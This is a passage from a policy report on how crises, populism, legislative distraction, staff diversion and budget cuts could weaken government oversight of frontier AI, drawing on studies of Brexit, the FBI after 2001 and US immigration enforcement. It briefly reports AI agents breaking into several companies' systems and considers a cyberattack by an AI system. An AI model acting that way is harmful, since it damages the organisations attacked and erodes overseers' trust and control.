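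One-third is a large share for a single cause, but the figure is rough because the studies measured insecurity and populism in different ways. It is also consistent with Margalit's view that most populist support has other causes. Stanig, whom Dolan quotes, thinks it is unproductive to treat economics and culture as alternatives.

Social status may connect job losses to votes against experts. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) reviews research suggesting that the far right's core supporters are often people who feel they have something to lose, rather than people already at the bottom. People can lose status through a worse job or a change in how society values their group. This might apply well to AI, since lawyers and programmers have a good deal of income and status to lose.

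### Office workers as the losers

Trade and robots mostly hurt factory workers, many of them without degrees, but AI seems likely to affect office workers with more education. These workers are more likely to vote than people without degrees, and in American surveys they tend to report more trust in scientists. A laid-off accountant might therefore want stronger regulators rather than a government that attacks regulators. The results for different American counties support this possibility, because they suggest that people's existing loyalties affect how they respond to a shock.

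This is only a guess, though. Educated people may trust experts partly because they think of themselves as experts. If AI made their qualifications much less valuable while government specialists kept praising the technology, some of that trust could disappear. The studies of trade and robots cover few highly educated people who lost out, so they can't show whether this would happen.

Job losses from AI could also be less geographically concentrated than those from trade. Autor and colleagues think trade had such strong political effects partly because the losses fell on particular places and on an easily identified group of voters. Office jobs are spread across many cities, so their loss may be less visible, especially if firms stop hiring rather than lay people off.

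Blame may matter more than either of these. People often blame globalisation for the effects of automation, which is the subject of *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had to propose layoffs at a company chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Mistakes like this probably help nationalist parties, whose main proposals concern trade and immigration.

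AI companies are harder to overlook than the makers of factory robots, because AI chief executives are famous and AI populists already blame them. If workers who lose their jobs blame the companies, parties that want to tax or break up those companies may gain more than the radical right. That could help oversight bodies, unless voters decide that these bodies are too friendly with the industry.

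Governments might also find it easier to compensate people who lose out to AI than those who lost out to import competition. Colantone, in an article from Bocconi University, notes that import competition caused whole industrial districts to decline, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and produce wealth that governments can redistribute. AI could produce such wealth on a much larger scale, though it is uncertain whether governments would tax and share it.

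### Surveys and experiments on AI

Researchers have started to test these ideas directly. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults realistic office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Those people became more positive about AI and no more worried about their own jobs, but they expressed more left-wing views on social policy. Haslberger and colleagues think people expected AI to help them but harm others. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so someone who now watches an AI agent do a whole day's work might react very differently.

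For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political message about AI, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. About 45 per cent said they would sign a petition on the subject. Across the whole survey, about 3 per cent signed one.

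The other participants each read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised support for government intervention by 6.7 points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also brought people's views closer together, because good news had more effect on pessimists and bad news on optimists.

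Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had said so little about AI. A politician who raises the subject might change people's opinions without getting them to do anything. That conclusion was reasonable in late 2024 but may already be out of date, because opposition to data centres has since grown quickly and AI has become a much larger part of American politics. The experiment also couldn't test how people would respond to years of campaigning, or to losing their own jobs.

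Two other experiments, which Battiston and colleagues summarise, suggest what affected workers might want. Anelli and others (2025) showed workers a video of a language model doing the most common task in their occupation. The video changed their support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Borwein and others (2024) found that AI and automation did less than offshoring to make people support candidates who promised to protect workers.

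Support for redistribution may still grow as the threat becomes more personal, as *What is Work For?* suggests for some groups of workers. But so far, most of this research measures opinions about policy rather than votes or trust in expert agencies. It gives little reason to think that exposure to AI is already turning people against expert-led government. If anything, people seem to want the government to do more.

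### How the American parties may divide

Leicht predicts in *AI & Jobs* that Democrats will oppose AI over jobs more than Republicans will. Democratic populists already criticise large corporations, and they can easily attack Republican leaders for their friendship with technology executives. Democratic voters are also more likely to be young, urban office workers, whose jobs look most exposed to AI. Leicht expects Republican voters to worry less, and thinks some might even enjoy seeing well-paid professionals in coastal cities lose out.

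Republicans would find it difficult to turn against AI even if many of their voters wanted them to. Leicht points out that they have been in government while AI spread, so they would struggle to campaign against it. They would also risk losing donors and supporters from the technology industry. Leicht instead expects them to argue that AI is improving the economy by creating manual jobs building data centres and other infrastructure. This prediction was more plausible when Leicht made it, soon after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Local opposition has since made data centres a less attractive campaign topic.

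Leicht acknowledges how uncertain this is, and either party could still take either side. Even if the prediction is right, oversight of frontier AI may improve little, because a Democratic government elected to protect office workers might concentrate on taxes, layoffs or limits on automation.

Partisanship could also weaken oversight, even if nobody dislikes experts. If Democrats become known as the party that wants to restrict AI, Republican voters may come to see a warning from CAISSI about a dangerous model as a Democratic argument. Republican politicians would then have a reason to ignore the warning, even if the tests behind it were sound.

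## How crises take legislators' attention

A crisis can take politicians' attention away from AI within days, while a populist government may take years to weaken an oversight body. Attention is probably the easiest of the five parts of state capacity for governments to lose. Legislators' attention matters a great deal because bodies like UK AISI and its American counterpart can't force AI companies to do anything until legislators find the time to pass a law.

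### Why attention is scarce

The BBC's *Did Parliament do anything that wasn't Brexit-related this year?* counted 177 House of Commons sitting days between June 2017 and July 2018. Bills share that time with budgets, ministers' statements and opposition debates. In the US House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its two-year term expires. The current term ends on 3 January 2027, so an AI bill still waiting in early December 2026 had about a month left.

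Legislatures can work on dozens of problems at once because they give most subjects to committees. But few committee staff can assess a technical AI bill, and a controversial bill also needs time from ministers or party leaders, who can deal with only a few hard problems in a week. News space is also limited, and politicians tend to focus on issues in the news.

### Long quiet periods and sudden jumps

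In *The Politics of Attention*, the best-known account of how governments ration attention, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that American politicians get far more information from lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and academics than they can use, so the hard part is deciding what to ignore.

A small group of specialists handles most policy subjects, such as a congressional committee, the agency it oversees and the interest groups that follow both. Policy may hardly change for years, even if the evidence changes. Then something brings the subject to national leaders' attention, and they have to catch up all at once. In the 1950s, for example, Americans mostly thought of nuclear power as progress. By the 1960s they had begun to associate it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. The facts had changed somewhat, but opponents had also persuaded people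 to care about problems that specialists already knew about.

A government needs a more serious warning before it acts when it is busy with other problems. The same warning might lead to a new law in a quiet month and to no action in a busy one. Governments can also overreact to weak evidence. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of the American invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction.

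Jones and Baumgartner looked for this pattern in government budgets in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005). They found that yearly changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 included far more tiny changes, and far more huge ones, than a bell curve would produce. The changes would form a bell curve if officials adjusted each programme every year by weighing many separate signals, because signals favouring more spending would partly cancel out those favouring less. Other researchers have found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school districts.

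This doesn't prove that attention causes the jumps, since a war can require a sudden increase in spending however carefully a government divides its attention. The theory is also better at describing jumps afterwards than at predicting them. If it is right, unrest could either push AI oversight aside or finally make leaders deal with it.

### When the news is about something else

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government sent no relief to the storm's victims. A similar storm had hit India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later, which made relief available.

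Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether competing news reduces the coverage and US relief that disasters receive, using about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The Olympic Games provide a natural experiment because their dates are unrelated to how much help disaster victims need. Disasters during the Olympics were 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the main American news programmes and 6 percentage points less likely to receive US relief. The effect on relief is large, since only about 20 per cent of all disasters received any.

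Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how long the top three stories lasted each evening. When those stories ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, the chance of relief fell by 3 percentage points. To check whether the big stories were simply distracting officials, they dropped the third of cases with the most competing news, and the effect remained. News coverage therefore seems to influence decisions even when officials have time to make them.

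An ambassador could make this decision alone, and it initially released no more than $25,000. Passing an AI law is much harder, so news coverage might matter less. It might matter more for small decisions, such as whether a minister responds to a worrying test result from UK AISI. Catastrophic AI risk may also get less coverage than other issues. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a drought has to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of being on the news. Television has even less to show when a danger hasn't yet killed anyone.

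### Donors and distracted voters

Closer evidence on legislators comes from Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*. They studied 666 votes in the US House from 2005 to 2018, covering about 217,000 decisions by individual representatives. For each decision, they estimated what the representative's constituents wanted and how much campaign money the representative had received from groups that wanted the opposite.

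Balles and colleagues then compared ordinary days with days when a mass shooting, terrorist attack or deadly disaster in the United States dominated the news. On 18 June 2015, for example, the House voted on repealing a tax on medical devices, the day after a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston. They left out votes on subjects connected to the event, such as immigration bills after a terrorist attack.

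On ordinary days, representatives with an extra $11,000 from donors who opposed their constituents' position were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote against those constituents. On distracted days, they were 20.8 points more likely to do so. Distraction made no clear difference when donors and constituents wanted the same thing, or when constituents were evenly divided.

Party leaders may also schedule votes to take advantage of distracted days. When different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, about nine more members of the House majority faced a conflict between their donors and their voters in votes on those days. But Balles and colleagues could link only seven votes to such scheduling, so most of the effect seems to come from individual representatives.

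Donors may give money to politicians who already agree with them, so the 8.3 points may not be an effect of the money. Comparing ordinary and distracted days avoids much of this problem, but only 63 votes took place on distracted days. The size of the effect also depends on a few very large donations. When these are capped, each dollar's effect is about a third stronger on distracted days than on ordinary ones, rather than two and a half times as strong. The method also infers constituents' preferences from campaign donors, who are richer than average, though the estimates match surveys and Californian ballot results fairly well.

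This finding could matter for AI regulation because most Americans think AI is developing too fast, while some AI companies spend heavily to prevent strict rules. If it applies to AI votes, those companies would do best when Congress votes during a week of riots or after a disaster. A shift of ten or twenty votes could defeat a bill in a close vote.

However, the study covers only final votes, and most AI bills never get one. A company that opposes a bill usually only needs it to stay in committee, where few voters are watching even when there is no crisis. The distractions were also brief and unrelated to the bills. Unrest over AI would put AI in the news, which might make voters watch their representatives more closely. The finding therefore applies better to an unrelated crisis than to protests about AI.

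### Brexit in the British Parliament

Some crises overload a legislature for years rather than days, and Brexit is a well-documented example. *The Brexit Effect* (Lloyd, 2019) found that it took up only about one-sixth of the time on the floor of the Commons between June 2016 and March 2019, or almost 63 full sitting days. Wilding, writing for Vice, reports a later estimate of one-fifth for the session that began in June 2017. The Institute for Government's *Problems exposed by the Brexit parliament will persist without proper reform* (2020) also found that Parliament spent most of its time on other issues.

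Parliament passed new laws only a little more slowly than before. It passed 26 government bills in the session's first 177 sitting days, or about 15 per 100 days, compared with 25 in 142 days, or about 18 per 100, the session before. But the BBC counted only 11 substantial bills that weren't about Brexit, and several were minor, such as one that raised the penalties for shining lasers at pilots.

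The government delayed a lot of more important work. These six bills were among those that it held back or failed to introduce:

- The Trade Bill and the Customs Bill each stopped for the best part of six months in 2018.
- The Agriculture Bill and the Fisheries Bill had passed their Commons committee stages by late 2018, but the government then kept them out of the House of Lords.
- The Public Service Ombudsman Bill had still not reached Parliament more than two years after the government published a draft.
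- The Registration of Overseas Entities Bill, which would reveal the foreign owners of British property, also stalled.

Andrews lists other delays in *We are entering a new phase of Brexit distractions*. A policy paper on care for older and disabled people was due in October 2017 and still hadn't appeared in January 2019. A promised paper on internet safety hadn't appeared either, and the tax authority had delayed or paused 39 projects. Some departments had also moved staff to Brexit work.

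Brexit was only one cause of the delay. Theresa May's government lost its majority in June 2017, so it risked defeat on anything controversial. The Institute for Government's *A low-key year in Parliament, but it's not all Brexit's fault* describes a strategy of avoiding even a slight risk of losing a vote. The Institute for Fiscal Studies adds that ministers changed jobs often and party discipline was poor, partly because of disagreements over Brexit. Andrews also blames Brexit for only part of the delay.

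Four of the six delayed bills were Brexit bills, which the government had strong reasons to pass. It shelved the Trade and Customs Bills because it risked losing votes on amendments. Parliament seems to have had enough sitting time, but ministers lacked the authority and the time to settle disagreements. If unrest affected a legislature in the same way, the legislature would probably keep passing uncontroversial laws while delaying an AI bill that split the governing party.

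The property register also shows how quickly a delay can end. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ministers wanted to know what Russian oligarchs owned in Britain. Parliament then took about two weeks to pass a law creating the register.

### Public worry during COVID-19

Crowding out would be most damaging if people had a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger meant less about another. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen et al., 2021) tested whether worry is limited in this way by surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. It found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which respondents rated as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

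Eisensee and Strömberg found that if news networks had covered a disaster in the previous three days, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover another of the same type on a different continent. News about one AI problem, such as job losses, might likewise make editors more interested in others.

But people can keep worrying about a problem while their government does very little about it. The United Nations postponed its 2020 climate summit by a year because of the pandemic. In Britain, the committee examining the Environment Bill stopped work in March 2020 and didn't resume until November. Lasting public concern would still be fairly good news for AI oversight, because politicians would face the same demand for action once the crisis eased. Concern about AI might be less durable than concern about climate change, though, since most people have had much less time to form firm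 opinions about AI.

### AI bills in Congress

Congress has discussed AI a great deal since the start of 2025 but has passed very little on frontier AI, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with any crisis.

Congress acted when nearly everyone agreed. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, became law in May 2025, with only two House members voting against it.

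In the same month, the House passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing many of their own AI laws, as part of a huge tax and spending bill. Technology companies wanted the ban, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again. Lobbying helped bring the proposal back, and disagreement among Republicans helped to defeat it. Leicht notes that the opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear AI will end humanity, and agreed on little except opposing the ban.

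The bill closest to real oversight of frontier AI was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to a testing programme in the Energy Department before release. Two days after the bill was introduced, a funding dispute shut down much of the federal government for 43 days. The shutdown might explain a delay of a few weeks or months, but Congress still had no such law a year later.

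Lobbying is a better explanation in this case. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. But many legislators sincerely believe that strict rules would help China overtake the United States. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because companies give money to politicians who already agree with them.

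An AI bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two leading figures on the American left, is failing because of plain disagreement. Leicht thinks it has almost no chance of passing and that even its supporters now defend it only as a way to send a message.

Supporters of AI regulation disagreed over a bill proposed by Anthropic. In October 2026 Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. The disagreement cannot be separated from lobbying,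 because the company was helping to write rules for itself.

If anything, trouble with AI had increased Congress's interest by then. AI agents had broken into several companies' systems over the summer, and leading AI executives were calling for federal rules. Unrest can't delay a law that Congress wasn't going to pass anyway, which limits the harm it could do. It would do more damage if it came just as legislators were close to a deal.

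### The European Union's delay

The EU had already passed its AI Act, whose rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028.

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused at first. But the technical standards for complying with the Act were late, and some member states had not yet chosen their regulators. Many European politicians had also come to think that regulation was holding back the continent's economy.

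Unrest did not cause the delay to parts of the AI Act, and the Commission had to give the Act more attention in order to change it. The late standards suggest a shortage of capacity, but this shortage existed in calm conditions. The proposal also kept the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and are much more relevant to frontier AI than the delayed rules.

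### Whether more attention would help

Leicht disputes the assumption behind worries about crowding out, that oversight would improve if politicians paid more attention to AI. Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes important to voters, the government response depends much more on how people feel about the economy, large companies or the president than on whether a policy would work. Politicians are then more willing to act, but they write less precise laws.

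Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, need public pressure, but argues that a badly designed frontier AI rule could do more harm than good. For example, it might lead companies to use their most powerful models only inside their own labs, where the public would have less influence over them. Leicht therefore wants specialists and companies to agree on such rules quietly, before most voters get involved.

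Public attention could also reduce experts' influence. In an essay on AI and jobs, Leicht expects politicians to ask AI companies and policy groups for advice first. If these experts recommend something unpopular, such as a universal basic income, politicians may turn to familiar ideas like tariffs, breaking up technology companies or restricting automation, as some American ports do. Politicians would then no longer treat the experts as trusted advisers, so the experts would have to rely on political leverage. They might also lose influence on catastrophic risk, since many of the same organisations work on both subjects.

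Safety campaigners face a related problem. Leicht notes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for a California AI safety bill. Such alliances bring in more voters but make it harder to persuade officials who favour rapid technological progress. Without alliances, however, no politician may be willing to take a risk for the campaigners. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on recent examples rather than measurements.

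The best reply is that companies usually get their way when the public isn't paying attention. Vin Weber, a former Republican congressman quoted by Balles and colleagues, said that if nobody else cares much about an issue, "the special interest will get its way". Balles and colleagues' results support him. They also found that distraction had more effect when constituents were more united, so it could be especially harmful on a subject where most voters want stricter rules.

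Leicht responds that supporters of AI regulation have money and access to politicians, unlike the small groups that once fought tobacco companies. Leicht adds that companies have a reason to compromise now, because an angry public might demand something much worse for them later. But that threat works only if companies expect voters to get involved eventually, so even the quiet approach depends on public attention. Leicht also admits to being troubled that this approach would delay the public's say.

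Anthropic's draft bill is a small test of the two views. The company had circulated it privately, much as Leicht recommends, and it was weaker than many safety advocates wanted. After Politico published the draft, Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Publicity seems to have made the bill more precise, though the criticism came from specialists rather than angry voters.

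Nobody could keep AI out of the news during mass protests about it, but Leicht's other suggestion, to prepare good policies before the public demands them, would still be useful. Britain was able to create its property register in two weeks partly because officials had published a draft bill in 2018.

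## How crises pull staff off regulatory work

A crisis can take inspectors and investigators away from their usual work even if the laws they need are already in place. Staff may be diverted, meaning they stay on the payroll but work on the emergency, or they may depart by resigning, retiring or losing their jobs. Diversion is easier to reverse, because the agency can order staff back, but it is also easier to miss, since total staff numbers may not change. Emergencies mostly cause diversion, whereas departures often have other causes, such as political pressure.

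### The FBI after September 2001

The FBI's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is probably the best-documented case of a crisis pulling staff off other work. In May 2002 the FBI made counterterrorism its top priority, and its director moved more than 500 agents to terrorism-related work. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the FBI had formally moved 1,143 field agent positions away from traditional crime by the 2004 financial year, most of them from drug investigations.

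The actual loss was almost twice as large. The number of agents working on traditional crime fell by 2,190, from 6,664 in 2000 to 4,474 in 2004. Headquarters had told field offices to follow up every terrorism matter, so they kept borrowing agents from other work. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) found that in 2003 the FBI was using 845 more agents on terrorism than it had planned. The loss did not show in the FBI's total number of field agent positions, which rose slightly between 2000 and 2005.

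White-collar crime, which includes fraud and corruption, officially lost only 118 positions, or about 5 per cent. But the Inspector General found that about 500 fewer agents actually worked on it, a fall of about 21 per cent. The FBI opened 11,901 white-collar cases in 2004, 40 per cent fewer than the 19,893 it opened in 2000.

Cases probably fell faster than staff because the FBI stopped taking many small ones. It raised the minimum loss that would justify an investigation, and the number of agents working on bank frauds of less than $100,000 fell from 111 to 20. The drop in cases therefore overstates the drop in work. But some federal prosecutors said that the FBI had moved its experienced fraud investigators to counterterrorism and that the quality of its cases had suffered, which counts of agents don't show.

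### Whether other agencies filled the gap

The diversion would have mattered less if other agencies had taken over the FBI's cases. *FBI Transformation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the evidence on this inconclusive. Between 2001 and 2003, the FBI's annual referrals of white-collar cases to prosecutors fell by 1,610, but referrals from other federal agencies rose by 875, so the total fell by only 6 per cent.

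The Inspector General's figures for particular crimes are less reassuring. The FBI referred 1,700 fewer bank fraud cases in 2004 than in 2000, and the total from all federal agencies fell by 1,701, so other agencies made up none of the FBI's reduction. For health care fraud, the health department's investigators made up about a third. Other agencies seem to have helped most where they already had the legal powers and expertise.

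In the Inspector General's survey, 9 per cent of local police agencies said the FBI's changes had harmed their white-collar investigations, and 11 per cent said the changes had helped. But in interviews, several local officials said that they lacked the skills and staff to investigate bank fraud and that many of these crimes went unaddressed. One federal prosecutor told GAO that criminals seemed to have learned the FBI's minimum and were keeping their cheque frauds just below it.

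### Nguyen's natural experiment

All this shows only that the FBI investigated less fraud. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, compared different parts of the United States to test whether investigations fell and whether people committed more fraud.

Nguyen compared FBI offices by the size of the local Muslim population instead of by how many agents they moved. Comparing them by agents moved could be misleading, because an office might have given up more fraud investigators if it had less fraud to investigate. The hijackers were Islamist extremists, and the FBI concentrated much of its search for further plots on Muslim communities. Offices with larger local Muslim populations were therefore pushed harder towards counterterrorism, for reasons unrelated to local fraud. The measure reflects where the FBI looked and does not indicate whether the people living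 there had any connection to terrorism.

The study then compared the change in fraud cases after the attacks at offices in areas with more Muslim residents with the change at other offices, as in the earlier example of the flooded and dry regions. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes only the extra fall at the first group of offices to the shift to counterterrorism.

Nguyen found that FBI offices that shifted further towards counterterrorism cut their white-collar referrals by more. Wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions also rose more in those offices' areas. This is better evidence than the Inspector General's that diversion causes harm, because it covers changes in crime as well as what happened to the investigators.

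The method's biggest weakness is that large Muslim communities are mostly in and around big cities. The attacks came soon after the dot-com collapse and shortly before the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. If those events increased fraud more in big cities than elsewhere, the method could overstate the effect of the FBI's change of priorities.

The Inspector General found that the FBI's New York office had 125 agents on financial crime in 2004, up from 120 in 2000, while Phoenix's number halved from 28 to 14. New York has one of the country's largest Muslim populations, so its office should have been under heavy pressure to move fraud investigators. One exception doesn't disprove an average, but this one suggests that Muslim population was an imperfect guide to which offices lost investigators.

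The finding on insider trading needs explaining because the FBI increased the number of agents working on corporate fraud, which included insider trading, from 159 to 258 after Enron's collapse. Insider trading could still have risen in some areas if the extra agents mostly worked elsewhere, or if traders thought the FBI was busy with terrorism.

Fraud is also hard to count because successful fraudsters hide it. Victims and local police may stop reporting crimes that nobody will investigate. A local official in South Florida told the Inspector General that he had stopped asking the FBI for help because it kept turning him down. If many people did the same, fraud may have increased more than was measured.

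### How long the diversion lasted

The FBI did not quickly move its agents back. During the 2008 financial crisis, ProPublica reported that the bureau had reassigned about a third of its white-collar agents since 2001 and was struggling to staff its investigations of the crisis. Ryder argues that the diversion had a "catastrophic impact" on the FBI's ability to deal with mortgage fraud. That may be right, but there is no comparable case that shows how the FBI would have done with those agents still in place.

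TRAC, a research group that analyses federal records, estimated in *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013) that prosecutions of white-collar cases brought by the FBI were 45 per cent lower in 2013 than ten years earlier. The FBI had grown from 11,097 agents in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012. The change in priorities that began as an emergency response to the September 11 attacks was still in place twelve years later.

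### The move to immigration enforcement

A government can also divert staff even when there has been no sudden attack. In 2025 the Trump administration set a goal of one million deportations a year and moved investigators from many agencies to help with immigration enforcement.

Estimates of how many people it moved differ widely. Tritt (2025), in *The impact of reassigning 6,700 federal workers to immigration*, counted at least 6,700 by August 2025:

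| Staff | Number |
|---|---|
| Justice Department agents, including FBI agents | 2,000 |
| Other agents of the federal firearms bureau | 2,050 |
| Homeland Security investigators | 1,800 |
| Diplomatic security agents | 600 |
| Tax agents | 250 |

The other common figure, about 25,000, comes from a January 2026 letter by Democratic members of Congress, according to *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026). The letter covers a longer period than Tritt's count and probably more agencies. Tritt left out immigration officials and prison staff because their agencies hadn't published numbers. Tritt also left out the quarter of the Drug Enforcement Administration's work that had reportedly shifted to immigration.

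These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody can check without a breakdown, which the letter asks the government to provide. The smaller figure is better supported and is best treated as a minimum. The larger one may be an accurate count of everyone who has done some immigration work, but not of lost fraud investigators. The letter says only that "many" of the 25,000 had worked on white-collar crime, although one of its leading signatories, Dan Goldman, later spoke as if all of them had.

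Neither figure measures how much working time the agencies lost. The firearms agents in Tritt's table had immigration work added to their existing duties, and field offices told some FBI agents to spend about a third of their time on it. If all 6,700 people spent a third of their time on immigration, the agencies would lose the equivalent of about 2,200 full-time staff, compared with 6,700 if everyone worked on it full time.

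Financial enforcement fell in 2025. Bantz reports that the tax authority investigated 34 abusive tax schemes, down from 92 the year before, and that fines linked to money laundering fell by 54 per cent. In *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025*, Hinton and Huffman (2026) counted 51 financial fraud prosecutions by the Justice Department's Fraud Section and federal prosecutors in Manhattan, compared with an average of 73 for the decade.

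Diversion of staff explains only part of the decline. Hinton and Huffman found that prosecutions had been falling since 2022, and TRAC (2025) found that white-collar prosecutions were already down more than 10 per cent by March 2025, before most of the transfers could have had much effect. The government shutdown that autumn probably reduced the fines. The administration also wanted less white-collar enforcement. In May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division argued that excessive enforcement of this kind burdened American businesses. The Fraud Section grew to a record 200 lawyers that year, but the number working on traditional financial fraud fell from 45 to 30. The Justice Department denies that helping with immigration has reduced its ability to prosecute white-collar crime.

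Staff were also leaving the government altogether. Just Security reports that about 300 agents have left the FBI since Trump's second term began. The Justice Department section that handles counterintelligence and export controls has lost a third of its staff, according to Tritt. These losses are harder to undo than the transfers. The FBI reportedly moved some agents from immigration back to counterterrorism within weeks of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, but it couldn't have done that with agents who had resigned. Cases often "wither on the vine" when lead investigators leave, says Daniel Stipano, a defence lawyer whom Bantz interviewed.

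### Whether AI evaluators would be moved

Riots alone would give governments little reason to move AI evaluators, who are few and have no training in riot control. Evaluators are more likely to be moved if an emergency calls for their skills. If hackers attacked banks or power stations during unrest, security agencies would want the people who test AI models for hacking ability. Intelligence analysts who follow foreign AI projects would also be in demand. One federal prosecutor told GAO that the FBI's good white-collar agents were "now working on cyber crimes", which suggests that skilled investigators can be moved to different technical work. That is one person's opinion, but other prosecutors also complained about losing experienced agents.

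Even a few transfers could badly weaken a small body. The FBI lost about a fifth of its white-collar agents and still opened nearly 12,000 cases. If an AI testing team of ten lost the two people who knew how to run its cyber tests, it might have to stop running them. It might also concentrate on the biggest cases, as the FBI did, and test only the main releases from the best-known companies.

The FBI cut drug investigations partly because another agency also did them. By that logic, governments should keep their AI evaluators in place, because few other public bodies can do the same tests. But a government under pressure might decide that the companies' own tests are good enough.

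General investigators are probably more likely than AI evaluators to be reassigned in a crisis, and some AI rules depend on these investigators. Homeland Security Investigations, which moved 1,800 agents to immigration work, also investigates illegal exports, which can include advanced AI chips. A government could keep all its AI evaluators and still become worse at stopping chip smuggling.

Nguyen's result about crime applies less well to frontier AI. Many thousands of people might commit fraud if they thought nobody was watching, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and they are much easier to watch. But missing one dangerous model could do far more harm than missing hundreds of bank frauds.

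A crisis can also make regulators work harder. In *Do Disruptive Climate Events Affect Environmental Regulators' Monitoring?*, Fan, Nguyen and Wu found that after major hurricanes, US Environmental Protection Agency offices in the affected regions carried out longer and more frequent inspections of facilities that the storms had missed. Those facilities then released fewer toxic chemicals. The likely reason is that a hurricane reminds environmental inspectors of the dangers they are supposed to prevent, whereas a terrorist attack has no such connection to bank fraud. Riots over lost jobs might therefore do little to make AI testing seem more urgent. A serious cyberattack by an AI system probably would make it seem more urgent, even if the government also needed some of the evaluators to help respond.

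## Regulators' budgets after the 2008 financial crisis

After an emergency, agencies can move staff back to their usual work only if they can still pay them. The British and American governments borrowed heavily after the 2008 financial crisis and then cut spending, and some regulators lost staff for years. Unrest wasn't the reason for these cuts, although cutting spending can cause it.

### How a slump reaches a regulator

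In a recession, governments collect less tax and pay more in benefits. Most borrow to cover the gap for a year or two. When they decide to borrow less, they often cut discretionary spending, which is the money legislators set for each department. Pensions and most benefits are harder to cut because the law guarantees them.

Suppose a government raises and spends £100 billion a year. Pensions, benefits and debt interest take £60 billion, and hospitals, schools and defence, which ministers have promised to protect, take £30 billion. Regulators share the last £10 billion with everything else. A slump then lowers tax revenue by £6 billion and adds £4 billion to the benefits bill. If the government borrows half of the £10 billion gap and covers the rest with cuts, it must halve the unprotected £10 billion. Real governments usually raise some taxes and spread the cuts more widely, but small unprotected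 budgets can still shrink much faster than total spending.

### British regulators

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain. Its government grant fell from £228 million in 2010 to £126 million in 2019, about 45 per cent before adjusting for inflation, according to the British Safety Council's *A perfect storm*. The grant had risen to £185 million by 2022.

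The HSE probably lost about 15 per cent of its frontline inspectors between 2009/10 and 2017/18. The ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* shows a larger fall, from 1,495 to 978, partly because the later figure leaves out nuclear inspectors, who had moved to a separate regulator. The 15 per cent estimate combines the falls before and after that change, and is close to the 18 per cent that the British Safety Council reports for a slightly longer period. The HSE's total staff fell by 35 per cent, according to *HSE under pressure* (2023), a report by Prospect, a union that represents inspectors. The HSE therefore seems to have protected inspectors at the expense of other staff.

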